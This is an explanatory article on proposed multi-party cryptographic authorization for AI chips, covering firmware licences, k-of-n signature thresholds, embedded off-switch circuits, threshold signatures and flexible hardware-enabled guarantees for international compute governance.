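# Multi-party authorization in proposed on-chip AI governance mechanisms

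## How a chip can be made to require permission from several parties

Multi-party authorization is a proposed way to govern artificial intelligence through the chips it runs on. Each chip would have a lock that opens only with digitally signed permission from several governments or other bodies. Depending on the proposal, this permission would be needed to run the chip, change the rules about what it may compute, or release records of what it has computed.

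Chips attract interest because they are scarce. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "AI chips" to mean the high-end processors that data centres buy for AI work. Training a leading model often takes thousands of them, and a few companies dominate several steps of their manufacture. A chip is a practical place to put a control because, unlike software or data, which anyone can copy, it has to be made, shipped and powered.

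Joint approval is meant to keep any one party from operating the control alone. If a single government signs the permissions, it has power over every other user of the chips, including foreign companies and states. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls this a single point of geopolitical leverage and expects many states to reject it. A second motive is to let each participant rely on the others being bound, so *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo of August 2024, aims for rules that no participant has the technical means to break alone. Sastry and colleagues warn that a system that stops any one party from acting alone also gives great power to every party that can say no.

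Multi-party authorization on chips is still at the design stage. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and put multi-party cryptographic control in the lowest of four readiness classes, "speculative", noting that no prototype exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Three include licences enforced by a chip's firmware, and four include prior approval of training runs by some authority, but no agreement has put these measures into force. Products on sale today can check one party's signature.

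### Firmware, keys and signatures

Firmware is the code that handles a device's lower-level functions, such as starting up. It can be much harder to replace than ordinary software, because many devices have a feature called Secure Boot, which lets the device start only if its firmware carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. Another feature, rollback protection, stops the owner from going back to an older signed version. The device stores a minimum version number in protected memory and rejects firmware with a lower number. Nvidia's documentation lists both features for its H100 AI chip (Petrie, 2024, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*).

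The signatures use pairs of keys, which are very large, mathematically related numbers. The approver signs with the private key and keeps it secret. Anyone may have the public key, which can only be used to check signatures. With well-chosen algorithms, nobody knows a feasible way to work out the private key from the public one on today's computers. A large quantum computer might make this feasible for the common algorithms, so *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) recommends signature schemes that resist quantum attack.

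To sign a message, the approver runs it through a hash function, which condenses a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The approver then combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature, a string of digits sent with the message. The chip recomputes the fingerprint from the message it receives and checks it against the signature using the public key. The check succeeds only if the matching private key signed that exact message. If someone changes a single character of the message, the fingerprint changes and the check fails.

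The chip doesn't need an internet connection for any of these steps. It already holds the public key, and the signed message can reach it by any route, including a storage device carried into the building. This matters for data centres whose operators keep them off the internet for security. In Petrie's licensing design, the owner of such chips would collect their identification numbers, send them to the regulator, for example by email, and load the signed files it sends back.

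The chip also holds no secret that would help an attacker forge permission. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) stresses that an attacker who scans the circuits finds only the public key. Replacing that key with the attacker's own would break the scheme's security, however, so it matters where the key is stored. Petrie's off-switch design fixes it in the circuit during manufacture. His earlier licensing design keeps it in the firmware, where the manufacturer's signature protects it from alteration.

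An offline check can establish that an approver signed a message, but not that the approver still agrees with it. The approver cannot rely on sending a later message to revoke permission, because the chip's owner controls what reaches the chip and can block it. Designers therefore make permissions expire. The chip counts time or work done and needs a new signature when the allowance runs out, so an approver can withdraw permission by not signing again.

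### What the signatures could approve

This permission to run is an operating licence, a signed file that expires. Without one, the chip stops or slows down. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likens licences to temporary passwords, each good for a set amount of computation. In Petrie's firmware design, the file specifies how much use it allows and which chip it is for, and includes a licence number that prevents the owner from using it twice.

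Because the licence file names a specific chip, approvers can single out one user. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an authority declining to renew the licence of a developer who has broken a regulation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers a government that reports some of its chips missing, while other states suspect it has moved them to a secret data centre. If the approvers can show that they have issued no licences for those chips, the other states have much less reason for suspicion. Approvers could also abuse this precision by withholding a licence from a company for reasons unrelated to safety.

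A ruleset, stored in a chip's firmware, determines which computations the chip will run. One rule might cap the computation used to train any single model. Rulesets are central to the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a proposed device attached to an AI chip that checks the chip's work against rules that can be updated. Approvers would sign each new version of the ruleset, which would generally be the same for every chip. As Petrie and colleagues observe, whoever sets the rules therefore cannot easily target a particular user. A rule that applies to everyone could still mainly harm one country. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly in that country.

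Signatures could also control access to usage records. A flexHEG could produce what Petrie and colleagues call receipts, verifiable records of how a model was made (such as the amount of computation used or fingerprints of the training data). The device could encrypt them so that only a chosen recipient could read them. In the scheme Aarne and Petrie describe, the user decides whether to answer a request for verification and may refuse an unlawful one. A joint-approval version would also require enough approvers to sign the request before the records could be opened.

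A voting rule that looks cautious for one of these decisions can be drastic for another, because refusal has a different effect in each case. If approvers refuse a licence, the chip stops or slows once its current allowance runs out. If they refuse a new ruleset, the old rules stay in force, at least until any expiry date. If they refuse a request for records, the records stay closed and the chip keeps working.

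Joint control over licences also depends on who controls the firmware that checks them. If the approvers' public keys are stored in firmware, anyone who can sign new firmware can replace the list of approvers. Even if ten governments share control over licences, a manufacturer that alone holds the firmware signing key, or a government able to compel it, could install a version that accepts different signatures or requires none.

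### Counting the signatures

Getting a chip to require several signatures takes little more than getting it to require one. Petrie and Aarne set out the procedure in a few lines of pseudocode. In k-of-n approval, the chip stores a list of n approvers with a public key for each. When a message arrives, the chip tests the attached signatures in turn, skipping any from a party that is not on the list and any second signature from the same party. It accepts the message once it has found k valid signatures, and rejects it if it reaches the end with fewer.

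Take ten approvers and a threshold of seven, so n = 10 and k = 7. Any seven can pass a decision, whatever the other three think. Three refusals cannot block it, because seven possible signers remain. Four refusals can, because only six remain. In general, r refusals leave n − r possible signers, and the decision fails when n − r is smaller than k. The smallest number that blocks is therefore n − k + 1, which here is 10 − 7 + 1 = 4. (Aarne and Petrie give the blocking number as n − k, which is one too few.)

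| Rule with ten approvers | Signatures needed to pass | Refusals needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 10-of-10 | 10 | 1 |
| 7-of-10 | 7 | 4 |
| 6-of-10 | 6 | 5 |
| 1-of-10 | 1 | 10 |

The two numbers in each row add up to n + 1. Requiring one more signature to pass a decision means one fewer approver is needed to block it, so no choice of k makes a decision hard both to pass and to block. Under 10-of-10, each approver has a veto, meaning that it can block a decision alone by withholding its signature. Votes can also be unequal. If one state held four of the ten votes and the threshold were seven, that state would have a veto, but the six approvers with one vote each would not.

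Low thresholds can also let contradictory rulesets pass. With a 5-of-10 threshold, five approvers could sign one ruleset while the other five signed a conflicting one, and a chip would accept either. With a 7-of-10 threshold, two conflicting rulesets could both pass only if at least four approvers signed both, because any two groups of seven share at least four members.

The chip detects only that a signature is missing, so it cannot distinguish a refusal from other failures to sign. The approver may have voted no, lost its key, missed the deadline or be in a dispute with its own parliament. Ansari lists the unresponsive signatory among the questions that proposals for multi-party control have not yet settled.

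### Licences that all must sign, and licences that any may sign

Requiring every approver to sign a ruleset protects chip users, since no new restriction can take effect without full agreement. The same requirement puts users at risk when it applies to operating licences, because a chip needs a new licence whenever its current one expires. If all ten approvers must sign, any one of them can shut down any chip in the system by not signing its next licence.

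A chip can instead accept a licence from any one approver. If ten governments can each issue licences, the chip stops only if all ten refuse. Aarne and Petrie suggest this design as a guard against abuse, because disabling anyone's chips would take a consensus among the approvers. Petrie and colleagues also mention it, alongside stricter designs in which all or a majority must sign. They connect the stricter designs with international accountability.

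Requiring every approver's signature and accepting any one signature are nearly opposite policies, although both count as multi-party control. Requiring every signature suits people who worry most about dangerous computation going ahead, since a single worried government can halt it. People who worry most about governments misusing the power to shut chips down would be better served by accepting any one signature. That is a weak safety measure, though, because one lenient approver out of ten can keep every chip in the world running, including its own, over the objections of the other nine. Under a 7-of-10 rule, seven approvers must sign to keep a chip running, so any four can stop it by refusing.

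The risk of key theft is a reason to require more signatures. An attacker who steals enough private keys can issue unlimited licences, and if one signature is enough to issue a licence, the attacker needs only one key. Petrie's licensing paper proposes joint signing for this reason, and suggests that a fraction of the approved regulators, such as two-thirds, might have to sign each licence. With ten regulators and a two-thirds threshold, a thief would need seven keys.

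The risk of sabotage, by contrast, is a reason to require fewer signatures. Petrie's off-switch paper considers an attacker who destroys the signing keys, which would disable the chips permanently, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. If all ten approvers had to sign, the permanent loss of one approver's key would be enough to disable the chips. If only seven of the ten had to sign, it would take the loss of four keys, just as it would take four approvers refusing to sign to block a licence.

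## Firmware licences for chips already in use

Chips with new governance circuits would take years to design and sell. In April 2024 Petrie worked out how much a regulator could do with chips that data centres already own. He proposed offline licensing, a firmware update that stops a chip from running unless it holds a valid operating licence. Two American research organisations, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had proposed such licences that January, and Petrie looked for the simplest version that could work. He published a design but did not build it. Most of the design is for a single regulator, so joint signing has to be added.

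### One licence from request to expiry

To license its AI chips, a company would send their identification numbers to the regulator, which could also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. If the answers were satisfactory, the regulator would create a small file for each chip, containing the chip's number, a licence number and an allowance, and sign it with its private key. The chip's manufacturer could then deliver the files from servers it already runs, which would save the regulator some work without letting the manufacturer approve licences.

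The allowance is a number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ of them, which a chip running at one billion cycles a second would use up in about eleven and a half days. He chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track running time closely. A cycle count doesn't show what kind of work a chip is doing, but he only wanted to switch chips on or off. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* reports that RAND's researchers had listed other things a chip could count, including energy used and data moved to memory.

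When the chip starts up, it first confirms that its firmware is genuine. Then it looks in its memory for a licence and runs four tests:

- The chip number in the file must match the chip's own.
- The licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before.
- The allowance must be a reasonable figure (a negative one fails).
- The signature must match the regulator's public key.

If no licence passes, the chip reports that it needs one and does no computing.

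Once a licence passes, the chip records its number as used and adds the allowance to a meter. The chip works normally while the meter counts down, then halts at zero and checks for the next licence. An owner can load several licences ahead of time so that work continues without a break. Switching the chip off erases whatever remains on the meter, so an owner who restarts a chip on the first day of an eleven-day licence loses most of that licence.

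### What the chip must already have

Firmware carries out all of these steps, so the design needs firmware verification (Secure Boot) and rollback protection to keep owners from loading firmware that omits them. Verification alone would still accept the older firmware that the update replaces, because the manufacturer signed that too.

Rollback protection only works once someone has raised the minimum version number stored in the chip. Petrie proposes that owners do this when they install an update, and that the chip confirm it by attestation, a signed statement about its own state. Even then, the protection blocks only versions below the minimum. If the manufacturer releases a version with a flaw in its licensing code, the owner of any chip with a lower minimum can install that version and keep it indefinitely. The manufacturer therefore needs to test each release thoroughly before it goes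 out.

The chip also needs secure non-volatile memory to record the licences it has used. This memory keeps its contents without power, and the owner can't rewrite it. With ordinary memory, an owner could restore an earlier copy of the record and reuse a licence.

Petrie suggests recording used licences in the chip's spare eFuses, which the chip can blow but never restore. He guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence takes one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a working life of five years could accept a new licence about every 18 days. With 30 spare bits, the interval would be about two months. This would limit how quickly approvers could stop a chip by declining to renew its licence. Petrie also describes a version without this limit, in which the chip produces a request containing random data each time it starts and accepts only a licence issued for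 that request. The chip then needs no record of old licences, but its owner has to contact the regulator after every restart.

Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 has all three features. Petrie infers the secure memory from the chip's rollback protection, since the chip must store a minimum version number. It is unclear how much of that memory is free.

Nvidia says that its data-centre chips have had firmware authentication since the V100, and that Hopper, the H100's generation, added a root of trust on the chip itself (the component from which all the other start-up checks begin). Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100* explains that each H100 has its own private key, fixed in its fuses during production, and uses it to sign a report on its firmware. A regulator could use this report to confirm which version a chip is running. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that, for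 customers using its Secure AI features, Nvidia does not support downgrading Hopper firmware from 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier, although the downgrade may still be possible.

This does not establish that the features would withstand attacks by the chip's owner. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) points out that commercial versions of these technologies are not usually built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. An H100's owner has had little reason to attack features that protect the owner's own data, but a licence requirement would give the owner a reason to do so.

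### The one-year estimate

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months to develop and a more robust version six months. In the best case, chips could be running the licensing firmware within twelve months, and a more secure version built into new hardware would follow in two to four years. He called the development times rough because chip companies don't publish the details needed for a firmer estimate. His main comparison was with the cryptocurrency mining limits that Nvidia put into some of its graphics cards in 2021. Those limits had to detect mining, whereas a licence check only has to count cycles.

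CNAS also saw firmware licences as a first stage, useful as an extra precaution when exporting chips to places where smuggling was likely. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to achieve adequate hardware security.

Petrie's estimate is more convincing on the engineering than on the rollout. New chips could ship with the firmware installed, but chips already sold change only when their owners install the update. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law where possible. Failing that, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, could make it a condition of easy approval for future purchases, or manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. These conditions would work on a large cloud company that wants more chips next year, but not on a smuggler who already has the chips and has no warranty to lose.

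The twelve months ended in spring 2025. That May, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* described research on AI chip licensing as "nascent". It listed open questions, including whether existing Secure Boot features were suitable for protecting licences and how to check licences across hundreds of thousands of chips. The closest commercial example it found was Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licences to unlock extra functions on a chip. In September 2025, Petrie still described the firmware version as something he had proposed. Policy papers continued to list the idea that year. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, for example, listed offline licensing as a way to enforce export rules, but warned that some of the mechanisms it listed might need years of research to be secure.

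The commercial incentive to add licensing firmware may also have weakened. Petrie expected Nvidia and other chip companies to be interested if the firmware let them sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise rule out, including customers in China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports that in January 2026 BIS formalised a decision to permit exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. A company gains less from adding licensing firmware when it can sell more chips without it.

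### Who approves the licences

Petrie deliberately doesn't specify who should approve licences. He says only that it probably shouldn't be the chip manufacturers, because they have a conflict of interest (refusing a licence could bring them bad publicity). He raises joint signing when discussing stolen keys and adds that the choice depends on which organisations regulate the chips.

The RAND working paper behind his design is by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues (2024). Its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, presents hardware mechanisms as a way to help achieve US goals for AI and to limit uses of US-designed chips, but names no approver. An American authority would be the natural candidate given that purpose. However, RAND's three components, a licence, a meter that counts use, and an action that slows or stops the chip, would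 work the same way whoever signed the licence.

Other proposals also rely on a single approver, but a different one. CNAS proposes that the manufacturer or a regulator renew the licence key. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that chips need periodic authorisation from the compute provider. By May 2025, hardly anything had been written specifically about issuing licences jointly. That month, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* listed "multi-party provision of licenses" as something technical researchers could still design.

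### Adding a second and a third government

If three governments license chips together, the firmware needs only a small change so that it holds three public keys and counts signatures. Replacing a key is harder. If someone steals one government's private key, the manufacturer has to release firmware with a new public key, and every owner has to install it. Rollback protection prevents a chip from returning to older firmware but doesn't force an update, so a chip that hasn't been updated will still accept signatures made with the stolen key. The other two governments could refuse licences to any chip that can't attest to the new version, provided that every licence requires a signature from at least one of them.

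The three governments would have to issue licences jointly, because a signature covers one exact file and all three must sign the same one. If each drafted its own, with a different allowance or licence number, the chip would reject all three files because each would carry only one signature. One government, or a shared office, would have to write the files for the others to countersign. The chip owner's application would also go to all three governments, so each would learn how many chips a company in another country has, where they are and perhaps what they are for. Some companies and defence ministries would make this disclosure their first objection.

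If 100,000 chips each needed a new licence every ten days, the governments would issue about 3.65 million licences a year, too many to check by hand. With three signatures on each, they would need nearly 11 million signatures. Officials would presumably decide which owners qualify and leave the signing to software. But the software would need constant access to the private key, which would make the key easier to steal than one locked in a safe.

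The frequency of late renewals depends heavily on how many governments must sign. Suppose a chip needs a new licence every week and each government signs on time 99% of the time, independently of the others. With one government, a renewal would be late about once every two years. If all three had to sign, the chance of an on-time renewal would fall to about 97%, and about three renewals would be late every two years. If any two of the three were enough, a renewal would be late about once in 64 years. Real delays wouldn't be independent, since a diplomatic quarrel could hold up several governments at once. Stored licences would cover short delays, but they would also let owners run their chips for longer after approvers decide to stop them.

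Petrie's paper does not address liability, which is harder to settle with more signers. If a national regulator wrongly withholds a licence, the company can appeal to that regulator or go to a court in the same country. If a foreign government withholds its signature, the company may have no legal recourse, because states are usually immune from lawsuits abroad over their official acts. The company might not even know which government to blame, as the chip shows only that it has no valid licence. An agreement would have to specify whether a government must give reasons for refusing, how long it may take, and who pays when a mistake idles a data centre. It would also need to cover cases in which all three mistakenly sign for a chip that its owner then uses for something dangerous.

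### Chips reported missing

Licences could be most useful to an international agreement when chips go missing. Petrie's 2024 paper describes a domestic case in which an inspector visits a data centre and finds that some chips are gone, and the regulator stops issuing licences for them. Whoever has the chips can keep using them only until the chips' current licences run out, and nobody has to find the chips or send them a signal.

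Refusing licences could also ease the kind of suspicion between states that Aarne and Petrie describe. For example, country A might report the theft of 20,000 of its chips, while country B suspects that A still has them. If B can verify that nobody is licensing those chips, it has less reason to break the agreement in response.

The voting rule determines whether country B can verify that missing chips have been refused a licence. If country A's own regulator issues the licences, B must trust A. If any one of three governments can issue them, A can still license the chips in secret. If all three must sign, B can be sure, without trusting anyone, that no valid licence exists, because it knows that it hasn't signed. Under a two-of-three rule, B must also trust country C not to have signed. In a group of ten with a threshold of seven, any four governments that trust one another and haven't signed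 can be confident that no valid licence exists, since only six signers remain. High thresholds are therefore better for reassurance about missing chips, despite the greater risk of shutdowns.

Stored licences complicate this, because the licence in Petrie's main design has an allowance but no calendar date. A licence that a chip has stored but not started therefore never expires, and someone could keep a missing chip switched off for two years and then run it on its saved licences. Petrie proposes that regulators ask for attestation that a chip has used its existing licences before they issue more, which would limit how many unused licences it could hold. If approvers never let a chip hold more than three licences of the example size, a missing chip could work for at most about five weeks at a billion cycles a second. B would then know the most computing the chip could do, but not when it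 might do it.

The method also covers only chips that already run the licensing firmware. A chip that disappeared before its owner installed the update will work without a licence. The method does not show what A does with the chips that remain in its declared data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme for checking this, which uses dedicated verification hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked.

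### Physical attack

Petrie acknowledges that the main weakness of a firmware-only design is that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to tamper with the hardware and bypass the licence check. He argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and might not work reliably on thousands of chips, and that a few unlocked chips are of little use for training a leading model. He also recommends unannounced inspections, independent testers and rewards for people who report flaws.

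Inspectors cannot check a chip whose location is unknown, and whoever holds it can work on it undisturbed. CNAS suggests that evidence of tampering may be enough security where inspectors can visit from time to time, but this does not cover missing chips. The blogger struct (2024) compared the RAND and CNAS proposals to digital rights management, the technology that stops people from copying films and games they have bought. The comparison is fair in one important respect, since both locks have to resist the device's owner.

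How much this matters depends on what the licences are for. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes firmware measures, alongside export controls, to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, and an imperfect licence check can do that. A government relying on licences for reassurance about a rival's 20,000 missing chips needs a much stronger check, since the rival may have the money and engineers to attack them all. In his 2025 paper, Petrie cited the risk of sophisticated physical attacks on single points of failure as his reason for moving the licence check from the firmware into the chip's circuits.

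## Off-switches built into the chip's circuits

A firmware licence check happens in one place, so anyone who bypasses it can use the whole chip. In his 2025 off-switch paper, Petrie proposes repeating the check in thousands of small circuits inside each chip, which he calls security blocks. Each block does a small part of the chip's ordinary work and stops when it has no valid licence. The design is for future chips, and Petrie reports no simulation or prototype.

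### What a security block does

The blocks sit among the circuits that do the chip's calculations, and each takes over a simple job the chip needs done. One block might add numbers, and another might send data left or right depending on the first digit of its address. Petrie wants auditors to check the chip's layout to confirm that every route through it passes several blocks.

Each block keeps its own usage allowance, which starts at zero when the chip is switched on, rises when the block receives a valid licence, and falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops its part of the work. The design is therefore fail-closed, meaning the chip stops when no valid licence arrives. Like an expiring firmware licence, it doesn't depend on an "off" signal reaching the chip.

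To get a licence, a block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. Ordinary circuitry on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and passes them to the approver, probably through the chip's owner. The approver signs each nonce and sends the signatures back. Each block checks its signature against its current nonce and the public key in its circuits, and adds to its allowance if the signature is valid.

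The nonce is what prevents an owner from using an old licence again. Once a block has accepted a licence it generates a new nonce, which the old signature doesn't match. The nonces are 128 bits long, so there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. Petrie imagines a million chips receiving some 36 trillion licences over five years, and puts the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one at about 1 in 10²⁵. (His total fits 10,000 blocks per chip, not the 1,000 in his footnote.)

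Unlike in the main firmware design, an owner also can't save licences for later, because each one is tied to a nonce that the block generated after the chip was last switched on. A thief who unplugs a chip to move it loses whatever allowance was left. But legitimate owners also need fresh approval after every restart, as in Petrie's firmware version with random requests.

### Why thousands of checks are harder to defeat than one

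Petrie argues that embedded blocks take away an attacker's usual advantage of needing to succeed only once, because the attacker has to defeat block after block without damaging the circuits around them. If an attacker can safely bypass one block 99.9% of the time, the chance of safely bypassing 10,000 blocks is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

That figure depends on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker must disable every block. Petrie writes this in his introduction but later writes that the attacker must disable "the majority". An attacker with a 99.9% success rate would fail on only about ten blocks in 10,000, so the protection depends heavily on whether a chip can work with ten broken blocks. Manufacturers already sell large processors with some faulty sections switched off. Blocks would therefore give more protection on routes that all data must take than in sections the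 chip can do without.

The second assumption is that the blocks fail independently. Ten thousand copies of one circuit share any design mistake, so a flaw that opens one copy without physical tampering would probably open them all. To address this, Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on each chip. Some would form their nonces from a block number and a counter instead of a random number. Others would use secret keys shared with the approver, or a long stored secret from which each licence reveals a small part.

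His main aim is to stop a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. A more ambitious goal is to resist a state that openly attacks its own chips.

### Area, power and licence traffic

Nearly all of a block's circuitry checks signatures. Petrie uses the elliptic curve digital signature algorithm (ECDSA), a common method that he estimates needs 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. This count doesn't include the wiring that carries nonces and licences around the chip.

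The gate count comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011). Their processor works with 163-bit numbers, but signatures today commonly use 256-bit numbers, which take more memory and time.

Petrie gives no figure for power. Wenger and Hutter report 3.2 microwatts for their processor at a very slow clock speed, on a manufacturing process much older than the H100's. Ten thousand such processors would use about 32 milliwatts, which is trivial next to the 700 watts an H100 can draw. At that clock speed, checking one signature would take about six seconds, which is acceptable for a licence that lasts half a day. The estimate excludes the counters, which run with every operation and might use more power than the signature checks.

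Licence traffic is heavier. Petrie puts the nonces at about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 nonces of 128 bits come to 160 kilobytes per chip, and the returning signatures would add about 640 kilobytes at a typical 64 bytes each. A network can carry this easily, but signing the nonces is harder. If 100,000 chips each had 10,000 blocks and renewed twice a day, as Petrie assumes in his nonce calculation, the approver would have to sign 2 billion nonces a day, or about 23,000 a second. Approvers could reduce the work by signing one fingerprint of all of a chip's nonces, but each block would then need extra circuitry to confirm that the fingerprint included its own nonce.

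### What researchers have built so far

Ansari classifies hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", a category for mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Work on the blocks has continued since Petrie's paper. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) cites "Security Block Architecture", a public code repository by Petrie and Peter Drotos.

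Forzani (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, developed a simpler off-switch further, writing it in register-transfer-level code, which describes a circuit precisely enough to simulate it. He tested it with two processor designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, and estimated that its cryptographic part would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area. The module disables or slows the chip when it receives an authenticated message, so blocking the message leaves the chip running. It also relies on a single secret key stored on the chip. His tests show that a chip can authenticate such a message with little added circuitry, but he didn't test thousands of blocks or approval by several parties.

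Ma and colleagues object that a full shutdown also stops harmless work on the same chip. They instead simulated slowing an Nvidia A100 by restricting its memory system, which cut performance by up to 80% in some AI workloads. A group of governments might agree more readily to slow a chip than to stop it, but Petrie's blocks can only allow work or halt it.

### Several signatures or one joint signature

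Petrie raises joint approval as a possibility but doesn't design it. He mentions in his introduction that hardware could require cryptographic consensus from several parties, recommends multiple signatures as a defence against key theft, and lists multi-party governance as future work. His diagram of a block has room for more than one public key. He specifies no threshold, no circuit for counting signatures and no way to replace an approver, and he leaves who decides outside the paper's scope.

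The most direct method is for every block to count signatures itself. For a 7-of-10 rule, each block would hold ten public keys and require seven signatures on its nonce.

The other method is a joint signature, or threshold signature. The approvers share one private key that none of them holds in full. With a 2-of-3 rule, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each approver gets a different point on the line, away from that axis. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point is consistent with every possible key. For a 7-of-10 rule, the line is replaced by a curve that takes seven points to determine. To sign, seven approvers each do part of the calculation with their own point, then combine the results into one ordinary signature without ever reassembling the key.

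The joint method needs no change to Petrie's block, which still checks one signature against one public key. With 10,000 blocks and 64-byte signatures, the costs for each chip would be:

| 7-of-10 approval | Separate signatures | One joint signature |
|---|---|---|
| Public keys in each block | 10 | 1 |
| Signature checks per block at each renewal | 7 | 1 |
| Signature data per chip at each renewal | 4.5 megabytes | 0.64 megabytes |

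The chip has room to check a separate signature from each party. A block can check the signatures one after another with the same circuit, so the main addition is storage for the keys. Ten 64-byte keys take up about 5,000 bits, which would make a 40,000-transistor block roughly an eighth larger. Giving each block ten checking circuits would be wasteful, since the blocks would take up 5% of an H100's transistors instead of about 0.6%.

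Joint signing shifts work to the approvers, because the governments' computers must exchange messages, whereas a government making separate signatures can work alone. At 23,000 nonces a second, the link between them would become critical infrastructure. ECDSA is also awkward to compute jointly, because the approvers must multiply two secret numbers when each approver holds only part of each number. Schnorr signatures, a related type, avoid that step.

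The bigger difference is in how the list of approvers can change. Petrie's design fixes public keys in the circuit during manufacture so that nobody can alter them later. If one of ten governments leaves the agreement, its key stays in every existing chip and its signature still counts. A new member can't get a vote on those chips. Designers could put the keys in rewritable memory and let the current approvers sign changes to the list, but every block would need protected memory, and an attacker who altered that memory could choose the approvers.

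Under the joint method, seven of the ten can issue new shares of the same private key to a different group. The public key stays the same, so the chips don't need to be changed. Any seven of the original holders could still sign with their old shares until at least four of the ten delete theirs, and the others have no certain way to check that they did.

Theft has similar effects. With separate keys, a thief who steals one government's key has that government's vote for as long as the chips last. The thief can then issue a licence with any six other approvers, and after stealing seven keys, even years apart, can issue licences alone. With a joint signature, the approvers can respond to each theft by moving to a new set of shares, which makes the stolen share useless. A thief would need seven shares from the same set, but would then have the complete key, and changing the shares again would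 not help.

Petrie suggests limiting the damage from theft by using different keys for different batches of chips. This would work with either method, although each batch would need its own version of the circuit.

Separate signatures are better for accountability because each licence shows which governments approved it, whereas a joint signature normally doesn't. Under either method, seven governments could secretly give their keys or shares to one of them and let it act alone, but with separate signatures the licences would at least show whose keys it was using.

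The joint method also needs more care at the start, because the approvers have to generate the key together before the manufacturer finalises the circuit. Anyone who generated it for them could keep a copy. The ability to replace approvers and recover from theft seems worth this extra work for chips that may run for five years or more.

### Remaining weaknesses

Some of Petrie's protections make joint control harder. He wants some blocks to use shared secret keys in case quantum computers break the common public-key methods. The same secret key creates and checks a licence, so any approver who holds it can license those blocks alone. That approver couldn't run the whole chip, because the other blocks would still need joint approval, but an approver who was the only holder of the key would have a veto over every chip. Avoiding this would require a separate secret for each approver in each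 of these blocks, all loaded before the chip left a trusted facility.

A random nonce also doesn't identify the chip that produced it. Approvers can limit how many blocks they license, but an owner with both approved and unapproved chips could choose which ones to run. The blocks that use a block number and a counter would help, since their nonces identify them. Without such identification, the design would be much less useful for stopping specific missing chips.

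Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block that also has to resist physical interference. He notes that the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface, with no single protected boundary around them. The transistor count seems easier to fix, since blocks three times as large would still take up only 1.5% of an H100. Designing and testing the extra protection would be harder. A faulty block could stop a chip that has every approval it needs, and the manufacturer couldn't correct the finished circuits with an update.

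Petrie also acknowledges that operators of isolated data centres may worry about random-looking data leaving their chips, because it could hide other information. Approvers and owners would also have to trust the design and manufacture of the blocks. The leading chip designers would need to do substantial work to add the blocks to a chip. Nvidia opposes the idea, and its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that kill switches "create single points of failure". Joint approval partly answers that objection, since no single government could switch the chips off under a 7-of-10 rule, but it wouldn't protect customers from a flaw in the blocks.

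## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees with jointly approved rules

An off-switch in a chip's circuits can only let the chip work or stop it. A flexHEG would give approvers finer control, because it would check what the chip is doing against a ruleset that they could replace. The approvers might, for example, let a chip run any existing model but not help to train a new one above a certain size. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that the check would take place inside the hardware because computations leave no physical traces for an inspector to find later. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium.

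The design exists mostly on paper. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) called flexHEGs "conceptual hardware modules".

### What the device contains

The rules run on the guarantee processor, a small general-purpose computer that accompanies the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne want its design to be open source, so that any government can compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen processors. They also want the processor to have about 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chip, enough to repeat the work of one of Blackwell's 192 processing units and so check samples of the chip's results.

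The guarantee processor monitors the AI chip through an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions reach the chip. The interlock can also block that path. Governments would therefore have less need to understand or trust the AI chip's own circuits, which manufacturers keep secret.

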